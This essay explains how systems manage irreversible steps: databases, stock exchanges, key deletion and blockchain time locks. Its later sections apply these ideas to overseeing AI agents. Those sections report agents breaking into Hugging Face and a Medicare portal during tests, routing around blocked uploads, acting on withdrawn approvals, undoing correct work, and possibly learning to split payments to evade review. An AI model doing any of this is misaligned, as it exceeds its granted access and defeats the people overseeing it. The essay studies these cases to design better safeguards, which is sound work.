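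The coordinator can safely treat a missing vote as a no, because if it gives up at this stage, the customer only has to try again. If the time limit for voting is too short, some transfers will fail unnecessarily, but no money will go missing, so the limit can be set without estimating the slowest response in a thousand.

A lack of response is a bigger problem after the vote. If the coordinator crashes when both banks have voted yes but neither has received the decision, Bank A can't safely deduct the £100 or release it. If it releases the money but the coordinator had committed, Bank B will add £100 that never left Bank A. If it deducts the money but the coordinator had aborted, the £100 will leave Bank A without being added at Bank B.

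Bank A can ask Bank B what it knows. If Bank B has received the decision, both can follow it, and if it has not voted yet, both can safely abort. But if Bank B has also voted yes and heard nothing, both banks have to wait until the coordinator restarts and reads its disk, and so does any other payment that needs the locked money.

This uncertain period normally lasts a fraction of a second, but after a crash it has no upper limit. Many databases therefore let an administrator force a stuck transaction to finish or cancel it by hand. If the administrator guesses wrong, the two banks' records disagree and somebody has to repair them. Many modern distributed databases use the safer method of keeping copies of the coordinator's record on several machines, so that another machine can finish the transaction.

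### Undoing a step afterwards

Locks held for a fraction of a second are tolerable, but a long transaction can hold up shorter and more common ones. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes splitting a long transaction into a sequence of small ones, called a *saga*. Each small transaction finishes and releases its locks before the next begins. The database guarantees that either the whole sequence succeeds or it runs *compensating transactions* to amend the completed part.

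A travel agent's program might book a flight, then a hotel, and then charge the customer's card. If the hotel is full, the program cancels the flight. Two-phase commit would require the airline to keep the seat locked until the hotel answered. With a saga, the program can wait a day between steps while a person checks the itinerary, without stopping other customers from booking.

The disadvantage is that other people can see and act on a step before the program reverses it. Someone who found the flight full may already have bought a more expensive ticket elsewhere, and cancelling the first booking does not give that person a refund. Compensation can also fail, because the airline may charge a fee or refuse to cancel. The program then has to keep trying or ask a person for help.

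Some effects have no compensating step. If a clinic's program emails a patient's test results to the wrong address, no later step can make them private again.

Programmers can reduce this risk by putting the irreversible step last. Suppose, with invented figures, that a program has to complete three reversible steps, each of which fails 5% of the time, and send an email confirming them. Sending the email first would produce a false confirmation in about one run in seven, and sending it last would prevent these errors. Most problems then appear while the program can still undo everything, although the reordering itself adds no time.

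### Why a stock exchange refuses cancellations

A closing auction ends the trading day on many stock exchanges. The exchange collects orders to buy and sell a share and carries out as many as it can at a single price, which becomes the official closing price. Until the auction takes place, an order is only a computer entry that the exchange could delete instantly, but the exchange refuses to delete orders in the last minutes.

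On the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), where trading normally ends at 4:00 pm, the cut-off for most orders in the closing auction is 3:50 pm. From then on, the exchange rejects any request to cancel or reduce an order, even if the trader typed the wrong number of shares or pressed "buy" instead of "sell". The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, approved this rule in its *Order Granting Approval of a Proposed Rule Change* (2022). Previously, traders could correct a genuine error until 3:58 pm. According to NYSE's 2021 instructions, they had to contact the exchange's staff because its computers already rejected electronic requests from 3:50 pm.

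In the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2021), the exchange argued that a complete ban would make the *imbalance* it publishes before the auction more reliable. The imbalance is how far the orders to buy exceed the orders to sell, or the reverse. Suppose there are orders to buy a million shares and to sell 600,000. Other traders see the difference of 400,000 and offer that many shares for sale. If the original buyers could then cancel half their orders, there would be twice as many shares for sale as buyers wanted, and the price would probably fall. A dishonest trader could cause this deliberately.

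The exchange also reported that nobody had asked to correct an order during those eight minutes since August 2021, about four months before it filed the proposal in December. This suggests that the ban would do traders little harm, but it can't show that ten minutes is the right length. The SEC noted that 3:50 pm was already the deadline for entering these orders, so the ten minutes follow an existing convention and were not derived from data.

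According to the SEC notice, the exchange, but not the trader, may temporarily lift the ban to correct a genuine error or prevent a severe jump in the closing price. The exchange can therefore stop a disastrous mistake without letting every trader withdraw whenever they like.

Other orders have a later cut-off. Brokers on the trading floor can use *D Orders*, which give them some discretion over the price. Since 31 July 2026, they have been unable to cancel these in the last minute before the close, according to PolicyRisk's *NYSE Smooths Out Auction Imbalances with Quick Rule Tweaks* (2026). Previously, the limit was the last 10 seconds. They can still enter new D Orders until 10 seconds before the close, so a broker who mistypes one in the 50 seconds between the two cut-offs has no time to cancel it. The published imbalance now includes D Orders meant for the auction from 3:50 pm, and brokers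 can still cancel those orders for the first nine minutes.

Nasdaq, the other large American exchange, chose different times for a similar auction. Under a rule in a notice reproduced by Justia (2019), traders could freely cancel orders to trade at the closing price until 3:55 pm. After that they could cancel only to correct an error, and from 3:58 pm they could not cancel at all. A January 2022 notice in the Federal Register (2022) still described corrections between 3:55 and 3:58 pm for orders with a price limit. Both exchanges had a similar reason to want firm orders, but Nasdaq stopped free cancellation five minutes before the close and the other exchange stopped it ten minutes before.

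HKEX, the company that runs Hong Kong's exchange, sets a fixed, public deadline for cancelling orders but closes the auction at a random moment. According to a guide from HSBC, traders can enter and cancel orders from 4:01 to 4:06 pm and can cancel nothing after that. The auction closes within a final two-minute period, which the guide lists as 4:08 to 4:10 pm, so nobody knows exactly when the trades will happen. This presumably makes it harder to move the price with an order in the last instant. A car or a spacecraft would be more dangerous if its operator had to guess the deadline, but here the uncertainty affects people trying to act late and does not reduce the time for cancelling.

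### When a payment becomes final

Banks need a similar cut-off for payments because they spend the money they receive. Suppose Bank C receives €50 million from Bank D in the morning and pays out €40 million of it by noon. Bank D then collapses. If the officials winding it up could cancel the morning's payment, Bank C might be unable to pay its own debts, and the failure could spread.

The European Union's *Directive 98/26/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (1998), usually called the Settlement Finality Directive, keeps a payment order binding if it entered the payment system before insolvency proceedings began. The Directive also bars anyone, including the banks in the system, from revoking an order "from the moment defined by the rules of that system". Each system's rules must therefore specify a cut-off, which can be the moment an order arrives or a later stage of processing.

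A bank that sends €5 million instead of €500,000 may still be able to recover the excess. The Directive preserves any legal right to recover money after fraud or a technical error, as long as the recovery does not revoke the original order. The recipient has to send the money back as a new payment, like a compensating transaction in a saga. If the recipient has spent the money or disappeared, the bank may recover very little.

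If one system passes orders to another and their cut-offs differ, an order could be final in the first and still revocable in the second. Since 2009, European Union law has required linked systems to coordinate, as far as possible, when orders become irrevocable. According to ESMA's *Article 39 Settlement finality*, the companies that hold securities such as shares and bonds in electronic form must also define this moment for their own systems and disclose their rules on finality.

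In December 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing the Directive with a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. The regulation would also harmonise how systems determine the moment of finality, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission submitted a proposal for a regulation on settlement finality* explains.

### Delays added on purpose

The cut-offs above protect people who have already relied on an order. Designers can also add a delay to protect the person who gave the order, or other people it would harm. The table compares three such delays.

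| | Sending an email | Destroying an encryption key | Changing a blockchain contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Gmail | Amazon's Key Management Service | Compound |
| Delay | 5 to 30 seconds | 7 to 30 days | At least 2 days |
| Who can stop the step | The sender | The customer's authorised administrators | Whoever the contract's rules allow |
| Who learns of it | The sender | Anyone watching the customer's logs or alarms | Anyone watching the public record |
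| Main cost | Mail arrives slightly later | Unwanted data stays recoverable for longer | Urgent repairs have to wait |
| Basis for the length | Convention | Convention | Convention |

Gmail holds each outgoing message for 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, whichever the user has chosen, and then sends it unless the user clicks "Undo". The button does not retrieve a message after Gmail sends it. The delay lets the user veto an action that will otherwise go ahead, whereas some AI agents wait for a person's approval before they act.

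Even 10 seconds is probably enough time to press the button. With the invented takeover times used earlier, about 8% of senders who noticed a mistake immediately would click too late if they had 5 seconds, and fewer than 1% if they had 10. But that calculation leaves out the time it takes to notice the mistake. A 30-second delay helps a sender who sees at once that the name in the address line is wrong, but not one who realises only the next morning that the attachment was confidential.

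Microsoft Outlook lets users set a rule that delays outgoing mail by up to two hours. This gives them time to remember a forgotten attachment, but it would be a nuisance for anyone arranging to meet in ten minutes. Microsoft doesn't base its choices on published data about how long people take to notice their mistakes.

### Thirty days to save a key

A company that encrypts its files can't read them without the key. Destroying the key therefore effectively destroys the files and any encrypted backups, and the cloud provider can't recover them.

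Amazon's key management service destroys a key only after a waiting period, which customers can set from 7 to 30 days. The default is 30. During that time, an administrator with the right permission can cancel the deletion. The key does not work while deletion is pending, so a program that still needs it will usually fail, which shows that deletion would be a mistake. Customers can set up an alarm for attempts to use the key. Without one, the failed attempt may appear only in a log that no one reads, and the waiting period could end before anyone cancels the deletion.

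The trial shutdown can also miss a program that still depends on the key. A server that has already unlocked a disk may keep running because it holds the disk's working key in memory. The failure appears when someone disconnects the disk and tries to attach it again, perhaps months later.

The waiting period works better the more often the company uses the key. If a program needs the key once every 90 days, and the deletion request comes at a random point in that cycle, a 30-day wait has about a 33% chance of including the next use, and a 7-day wait has about an 8% chance. Only a wait of at least 90 days is certain to include it. For accounts that a company opens once a year, the wait would need to be a year.

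A customer could therefore calculate a suitable waiting period from the longest gap between uses of the key. The providers' defaults are round numbers that differ. Google's key service waits 30 days by default, up from 24 hours previously, but the customer can choose another period when creating the key. Microsoft's Azure Key Vault keeps deleted keys recoverable for 7 to 90 days, 90 by default. Losing a key is equally permanent with all three companies, so the danger alone can't explain the differences. None of the three supports its default with published data on how late customers discover they still need a key.

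When the destruction is deliberate, a longer wait means that a company that has promised to erase a former customer's data may have to leave it recoverable for another month. For anyone unsure about a key, disabling it without scheduling its deletion is better than setting a long countdown. The company can then test for as long as it likes, and forgetting about the key does no harm beyond a small monthly charge.

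The waiting period also protects against a malicious administrator or a stolen password, but only if the attacker can't shorten it. Amazon's customers can set a minimum length in their permissions. Azure offers *purge protection*, which stops everyone, including the customer's own administrators, from destroying a deleted key before the period ends. This is the reverse of a cut-off, because it forbids people to bring the irreversible step forward.

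### Time locks on a public ledger

A *smart contract* is a program that runs on a blockchain, which is a shared public record, and it often holds other people's money. Administrators or holders of voting tokens can change the rules of some contracts. A *time lock* delays an approved change, in public view, before it takes effect.

Compound, a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain, uses a time lock that delays changes by at least 2 days and at most 30. A change expires if nobody carries it out within 14 days after its delay ends. Users who dislike a change may be unable to cancel it, but they can usually withdraw their money before it happens. Unlike every other delay in this section, a time lock can therefore protect people who have no control over the step itself.

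The delay also applies to repairs. In September 2021, an error in a change that Compound's token holders had approved caused the service to give some users far too many of its own tokens. About 280,000 tokens, worth roughly 80 million dollars, were at risk. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said that nobody could switch off the payments and that any correction would take seven days, including the review, the vote and the time lock. During the wait, a user triggered a routine transfer that exposed about 200,000 more tokens to the same error. Some recipients voluntarily returned what they had received.

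Designers can avoid this problem by letting a small group pause a contract immediately while keeping the delay on changes to its rules. Compound had such a pause for borrowing and some other functions, but it did not cover the faulty payments. A pause is an abort, so it requires much less trust than the power to rewrite the contract, although someone who misuses it can still lock people out of their money for a while.

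A time lock also has to come after the decisive vote. Beanstalk, another Ethereum project, required a day between an emergency proposal and its execution, but no delay after the vote. In April 2022, an attacker submitted a proposal to hand over the project's funds and waited out the day. The attacker then borrowed enough money to obtain a two-thirds majority of the votes, passed the proposal, took the funds and repaid the loan, all in one transaction. The project lost about $182 million.

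The proposal had been public the whole day, and nobody stopped it. Until the vote, it looked like any other proposal with no support. If the 24-hour delay had come after the vote, everyone could have seen that the proposal had passed and would take effect the next day. The loan would not have worked either, because the attacker had to repay it in the same transaction, before the proposal could take effect.

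## Do minimum lead-time rules work for AI agents?

An *AI agent* is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools, such as a web browser or a company's payment system. It works too fast for anyone to take over in the middle of an action but, unlike a car, it can usually wait. If it prepares a payment and then stops, the money isn't sent, so the designer can give the reviewer as much time as the decision needs.

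Lead-time rules probably suit AI agents better than cars. If an agent must wait for approval before it acts, a slow reviewer usually causes only delay. The lead-time inequality matters only if the agent goes ahead when nobody objects.

The main reason for a cut-off, that a late stop can itself be dangerous, also disappears. A spacecraft's escape manoeuvre two metres from the space station may cause the collision it was meant to prevent, whereas someone who wrongly cancels an email can write it again. If a needless stop does a thousandth as much harm as the mistake it might have prevented, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above about 0.1%. Designers should therefore normally let people stop an agent at any time up to the commit point.

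*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes measures of such a handover, including the time until a person acknowledges the request, the time until that person is in competent control, and the actions the agent takes during the delay. The last is like the distance a car covers before its driver responds. If the hold works, the agent should take no irreversible actions during the delay.

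A hold helps only if the designer knows which actions need one, and some agents have done damage that nobody noticed for weeks.

### Choosing which actions to hold

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental agent from Microsoft that browses the web and runs programs for its user. The agent asks for approval before actions classed as always irreversible, does not ask before those classed as never irreversible, and uses a language model to decide whether to ask before those classed as possibly irreversible. An employee who uses it to book a shuttle bus, for example, has to approve the booking. The user can also pause the agent at any point or take over its browser immediately.

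Mozannar and colleagues wanted to interrupt users as little as possible but had no data on the right time to interrupt. They chose the agent's instructions on when to ask for help by testing the system informally.

Most actions probably don't need a hold. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by Anthropic customers' agents and classed only 0.8% as irreversible. At that rate, a designer could let 124 actions in 125 go ahead without asking anyone. But Anthropic's own model, Claude, did the classifying and looked at each action separately, so it could miss irreversible harm caused by a combination of steps. For example, an agent might read a confidential file and then post a summary of it in a public forum. Each step can look harmless on its own, but together they disclose confidential information.

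An agent can do harm just by reading a file, and the reading cannot be undone. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending in June 2026 gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. A gate that holds only payments, messages and deletions would have let this agent through.

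*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 263 pairs of tasks to test whether an agent could itself call for help in time, as an automated car does. The two tasks in each pair were almost identical, but one contained a reason to stop, such as contradictory instructions or a failed tool. An agent passed only if it completed the task without a reason to stop and declined or asked a question in the other. The best of 17 models passed 59.5% of the pairs, and 13 passed fewer than half.

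Some agents detected the problem too late. For example, an agent asked to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one might cancel first, then find no suitable seat and report that the rebooking had failed. By the time it asked for help, the cancellation could not be undone. Models that were better at completing tasks were not reliably better at stopping when they should, so designers can't rely on more capable models to solve this. The software around the model has to enforce the pause, because it can block an action even when the model would go ahead.

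### Tests of approval gates

Such software is often called an *approval gate*. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested one on agents that had finished a job correctly and were then falsely accused of causing a problem. In one task, a manager blamed a security setting that a website needed for encrypted connections. No replacement was available, so removing the setting would cut off every visitor. One leading model acknowledged this and removed it anyway.

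The researchers call this *over-correction*. They pooled results from two models, each running in four agent programs. Without a gate, the agents damaged correct work in 41.89% of runs. With a gate that held back irreversible actions until the agent cited checkable evidence or a user confirmed a second time, the figure fell to 11.91%, a reduction of about 72%.

A written instruction worked almost as well. Telling the agents to present new evidence before undoing verified work, without blocking any action, reduced over-correction to 13.15%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making the agent justify itself, which requires no human reviewer. Every accusation in the test was false, so a gate that refused all corrections would have scored perfectly. The result therefore doesn't show how often this gate would block a necessary repair.

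In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) describe a system that pauses an agent before its next action if required information is missing, the agent can't confirm the current state, or nobody has authorised that step. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios, the system blocked between 87.5% and 91% of hazardous actions, and between 75% and 92% of authorised tasks remained usable. They also found that designers can block more hazardous actions by interrupting more authorised tasks, or the reverse, so a bank might accept more interruptions than a travel agency would.

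Agents often run several actions in parallel, and pausing one does not necessarily pause the others. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) found that approval pauses in several agent frameworks did not hold back every action. A company that relies on a pause should test it while the agent is running several actions at once.

### Why an approval can be out of date

A hold gives a person time to decide, but the relevant facts may change during it. As an invented example, suppose something relevant to an approval changes at random about once every ten hours. An approval that the agent uses within 30 seconds has less than one chance in 1,000 of being out of date. The chance rises to about 10% after an hour and 55% after eight hours. A manager who approves a batch of actions in the evening may have approved something quite different from what the agent does in the morning.

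In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examined 17 published security notices about three agent products. In five, an approval remained valid after a relevant fact had changed, such as the contents of the approved script. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the approval did not cover what the agent did. For instance, permission to update one customer's support ticket must not allow an agent to update another customer's.

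Even a program that checks for changes can go wrong if it checks each fact separately. In one of the paper's examples, a manager approves a change to version 7 of a ticket. The ticket then moves to version 8, and the manager approves the change again but later withdraws this second approval. The program finds a valid approval, the one for version 7, and then confirms that version 8 is current. It allows the change, although there is no longer a valid approval for changing version 8.

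Santos-Grueiro's remedy is *commit-time authorization*. At the moment the software carries out an action, it checks that one complete and current approval covers exactly that action. If any part of the approval has expired, the software blocks the action. This repeated check needs no person and adds less than 1 millisecond on average to an operation that takes about 50 milliseconds.

Leaving the check to the agent is less reliable. Santos-Grueiro told five models the authorisation rule and then changed the facts while they worked. With prompt notice of a change, three models avoided nearly all unauthorised actions. Without notice, all five usually went ahead, even when they could have looked up the change.

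In another test, agents fixed software faults and tried to publish the result after someone had withdrawn permission. A service that checked only whether the software had changed accepted all 12 attempts. A service with the full check accepted none, and in 11 of the 12 cases the agent then published to a separate test site, which it was still allowed to use and which its instructions had named as an alternative.

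The method depends on the designer listing every fact that matters and routing every action through the check. It also can't take back information that has already left the system.

### When stopping halfway does harm

A person who stops an agent between two connected steps can leave things worse than if the agent had finished or never started. In the flight example, stopping the agent is harmless until it cancels the old flight, but stopping it just after that leaves the traveller without a seat. Booking the new flight first would remove this danger, though the traveller would briefly be paying for both.

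The same thing can happen when an agent moves a company's records to a new database. Suppose an agent has moved 6,000 of 10,000 customer accounts when somebody presses stop. If the company's staff still use the old database, they may see wrong balances for those 6,000 accounts, and any payments they enter for them will go into the wrong database. A designer can prevent this by making the software record where each account is, so that it is safe to stop after any account.

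Some agents also manage things that keep changing while the agent is paused. A paused trading agent that holds shares still loses money if the price falls. Its safe state therefore has to include someone or something that looks after the shares, even though the agent has no physical momentum.

In these cases the cut-off applies again, but only for a short part of the work. As in the ATV's emergency departure, people could decide before the first irreversible step and then let the connected steps run as a single unit. Compensating transactions would help if a later step failed.

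However, the ATV's engineers knew the sequence in advance, whereas an agent often plans as it goes, so no engineer has worked out where it can safely stop. One sensible precaution is to stop the agent and have an ordinary program with fixed steps finish or reverse the current unit of work. This only works if someone has prepared such a program for the job, which is a good reason to keep agents away from jobs without one.

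### Days or weeks to notice

Everything so far assumes that somebody knows a decision is needed. In two incidents in 2026, the company responsible learned what its agents had done only after it was too late to prevent it.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 11–13 July | 18 June (US time) |
| OpenAI learned of it | 20 July | By 12 August |
| Delay from the start | 9 days | Up to 8 weeks |

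In July, agents in an internal OpenAI security test broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report gives the sequence of events. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. A monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents on 19 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence connecting them to the break-in.

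According to OpenAI, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May, before the break-in. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, an alert led staff to the test, and the people on call advised that it did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after another alert, OpenAI took the affected system offline. It made changes and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the activity that led to the break-in began the next day.

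The people on call therefore had plenty of time and a working way to stop the test, but they did not understand what they were seeing. OpenAI writes that those leading the response on 5 July did not see the significance of the agents' messages. The case resembles the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in which pilots reacted quickly without knowing what was wrong. Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in, because later tests could have gone the same way.

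Most of these dates come from OpenAI. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also analysed the incident, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore doesn't cover the week in which OpenAI failed to connect its agents with the break-in.

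The Medicare delay was longer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the access to 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States) and reports that OpenAI had a record of it by 12 August. OpenAI emailed the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after it happened. The government's systems had also missed the access, and Cyprus Mail reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why.

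Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have said that their models broke into real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Detection time is the first term in the lead-time inequality, and in these cases it was far longer than the other terms. A ten-second hold doesn't help if nobody notices the problem for nine days, and holding every action for nine days would make the agent useless. An approval gate avoids this delay by bringing in a person before the action. But it only covers actions that pass through it, and the agents in both incidents were acting outside the limits their developers had intended. A gate therefore needs strict limits on what the agent can reach, so that the agent can't bypass it.

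Automated monitoring might also have shortened the delay. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the security test to measure everything the models could do. It later ran the automatic review system from its commercial products on some of the records, and the system flagged many dangerous actions. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew which records contained trouble, and someone would still have had to act on the warnings.

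### How many reviewers would it take?

A company that wants a person to approve every irreversible action needs enough reviewers to keep up with its agents. In a hypothetical example, each agent takes 30 irreversible actions an hour and each review takes 30 seconds. Each agent then needs 15 minutes of review time an hour, so one person can cover four agents, and 1,200 agents need 300 reviewers.

Those 300 people would have no spare time. The average delay before a review begins is shown below, assuming that requests arrive at random, each reviewer handles only their own agents, and the agents carry on with other work while they wait.

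| Agents per reviewer | Share of time busy | Average wait | Reviewers for 1,200 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 5 s | 1,200 |
| 2 | 50% | 15 s | 600 |
| 3 | 75% | 45 s | 400 |
| 4 | 100% | Keeps growing | 300 |

Reviewers would work more efficiently if they shared a single queue, but the need for shifts has a larger effect on staffing. Agents can run all 168 hours of the week, and a full-time employee works about 40. Keeping 300 reviewers on duty at all times would therefore take 1,260 people, which is more than one per agent.

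The number of reviewers needed depends heavily on which actions require review. If an agent acts once every ten seconds and 0.8% of its actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's data, it needs approval about three times an hour. One person could then cover about 41 agents, and 1,200 agents would need about 30 reviewers at a time. Reviewing every action would take 3,600 reviewers. Sorting actions by whether they can be undone makes human approval practical, so mistakes in the sorting are serious.

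These sums also assume that people really review what they approve. Anthropic reports otherwise in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which covers its agent for programmers. Users approved 97% of permission requests. Most requests were probably harmless, but the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each tester's session, the researchers replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command that would never run.

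143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command, while an automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests. The reviewer in the example, who covers four agents, would reach 50 requests in 25 minutes.

The automated check and the testers together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone, so adding a tired reviewer to a good automatic filter gains very little. But Anthropic sells the product and was explaining why it had made the automated check the default. The testers also worked in an artificial setting, where a mistake would have no consequences for them, and people may read more carefully when they could delete their own work. The figures cover only dangerous commands, so they don't show how often the check stops a harmless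 one.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own setting, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant requests tire people, but notes that the automated check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems.

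People seem to pay more attention when an agent asks less often and about something larger. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Some users may have rejected a plan only because they wanted a different approach, so these figures don't prove that users catch more dangers when reviewing plans. They do suggest that many users consider a plan before approving it. A company could combine plan approval with commit-time checks, since an approved plan may be out of date by the time the agent reaches its last step.

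Users supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's earlier study, newer users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is the work Claude Code does between one user message and the next.) Anthropic takes this as evidence that experienced users watch the agent and step in when necessary.

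That reading is plausible, but many interruptions were unrelated to safety. About 17% happened because the agent was slow or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. Users can also interrupt in time only if they are watching before the commit point. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, but the longest exceed 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long.

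*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends that companies measure their reviewers' attention by inserting faulty proposals among the real ones and preventing them from taking effect, much as Anthropic's experiment did. It warns that if reviewers approve everything as a formality, the agent is more independent in practice than the company's policy states.

### Could an agent learn to get past the cut-off?

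Many agents learn by trial and error through *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. If people can stop the agent only before a certain point, the agent might learn to get past that point quickly.

In an invented example, an agent earns 1 point for each completed payment and nothing if a reviewer stops it. Reviewers stop one large payment in ten, so large payments earn 0.9 points on average. If the agent splits a payment into pieces too small to need review, it earns the full point every time. Training will then favour splitting payments, though nobody asked for this and the agent need not understand what a reviewer is.

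Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied the general problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). In their example, a robot earns more reward for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting them inside. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it in to keep it dry. The robot loses reward each time, so it may learn to stay indoors even in good weather.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if interruptions don't change what it eventually learns to do. Some learning methods already have this property. One of them, Q-learning, estimates the value of an action by assuming that the agent will make the best choices afterwards, so a forced stop doesn't distort the estimate. Sarsa lacks the property because it learns from what actually happened next, including the interruption, but Orseau and Armstrong showed how to modify it to be safely interruptible.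 Their proofs cover idealised agents that can keep exploring their surroundings. These agents are very different from a language model with internet access.

In the payment example, a developer could leave stopped payments out of the training data. The average reward for large payments would rise to 1 point, so splitting them would bring no advantage. But reviewers often stop payments for good reasons, and the agent would learn nothing from those stops. It would be better to penalise the mistake wherever it occurs, even in payments that nobody stopped. Sending small payments through the same gate whenever they add up to a large one would also remove the incentive to split.

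The incidents of 2026 show that agents can treat an obstacle as something to get around, though they don't show agents hurrying to reach a known cut-off. OpenAI concluded that the agents in the Hugging Face incident were looking for the answers to their test instead of solving it as intended. Anthropic describes a milder case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. An automated check blocked this and asked the user what to do.

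Repeated attempts to get past a gate are therefore a useful warning. Claude Code goes back to asking its user for approval after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, if it can't make progress. A designer could go further and stop the agent, especially one that handles money.

### The stop function in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while the systems are in use. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A button that freezes a database transfer halfway and leaves wrong balances on the screen would probably not meet this requirement.

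The article sets no lead time in seconds and does not address cut-offs. It requires measures that suit the system's risks, its independence and the setting in which people use it. It also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. It requires a specific check only for certain systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces, where at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

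These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a change in July 2026 postponed them. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants or judging whether someone can repay a loan, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

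Many agents will fall outside Article 14 even then. An agent that writes software or books flights is not high-risk unless someone uses it for one of the purposes the Act covers. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, so Article 14 would probably not have applied to the internal test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.
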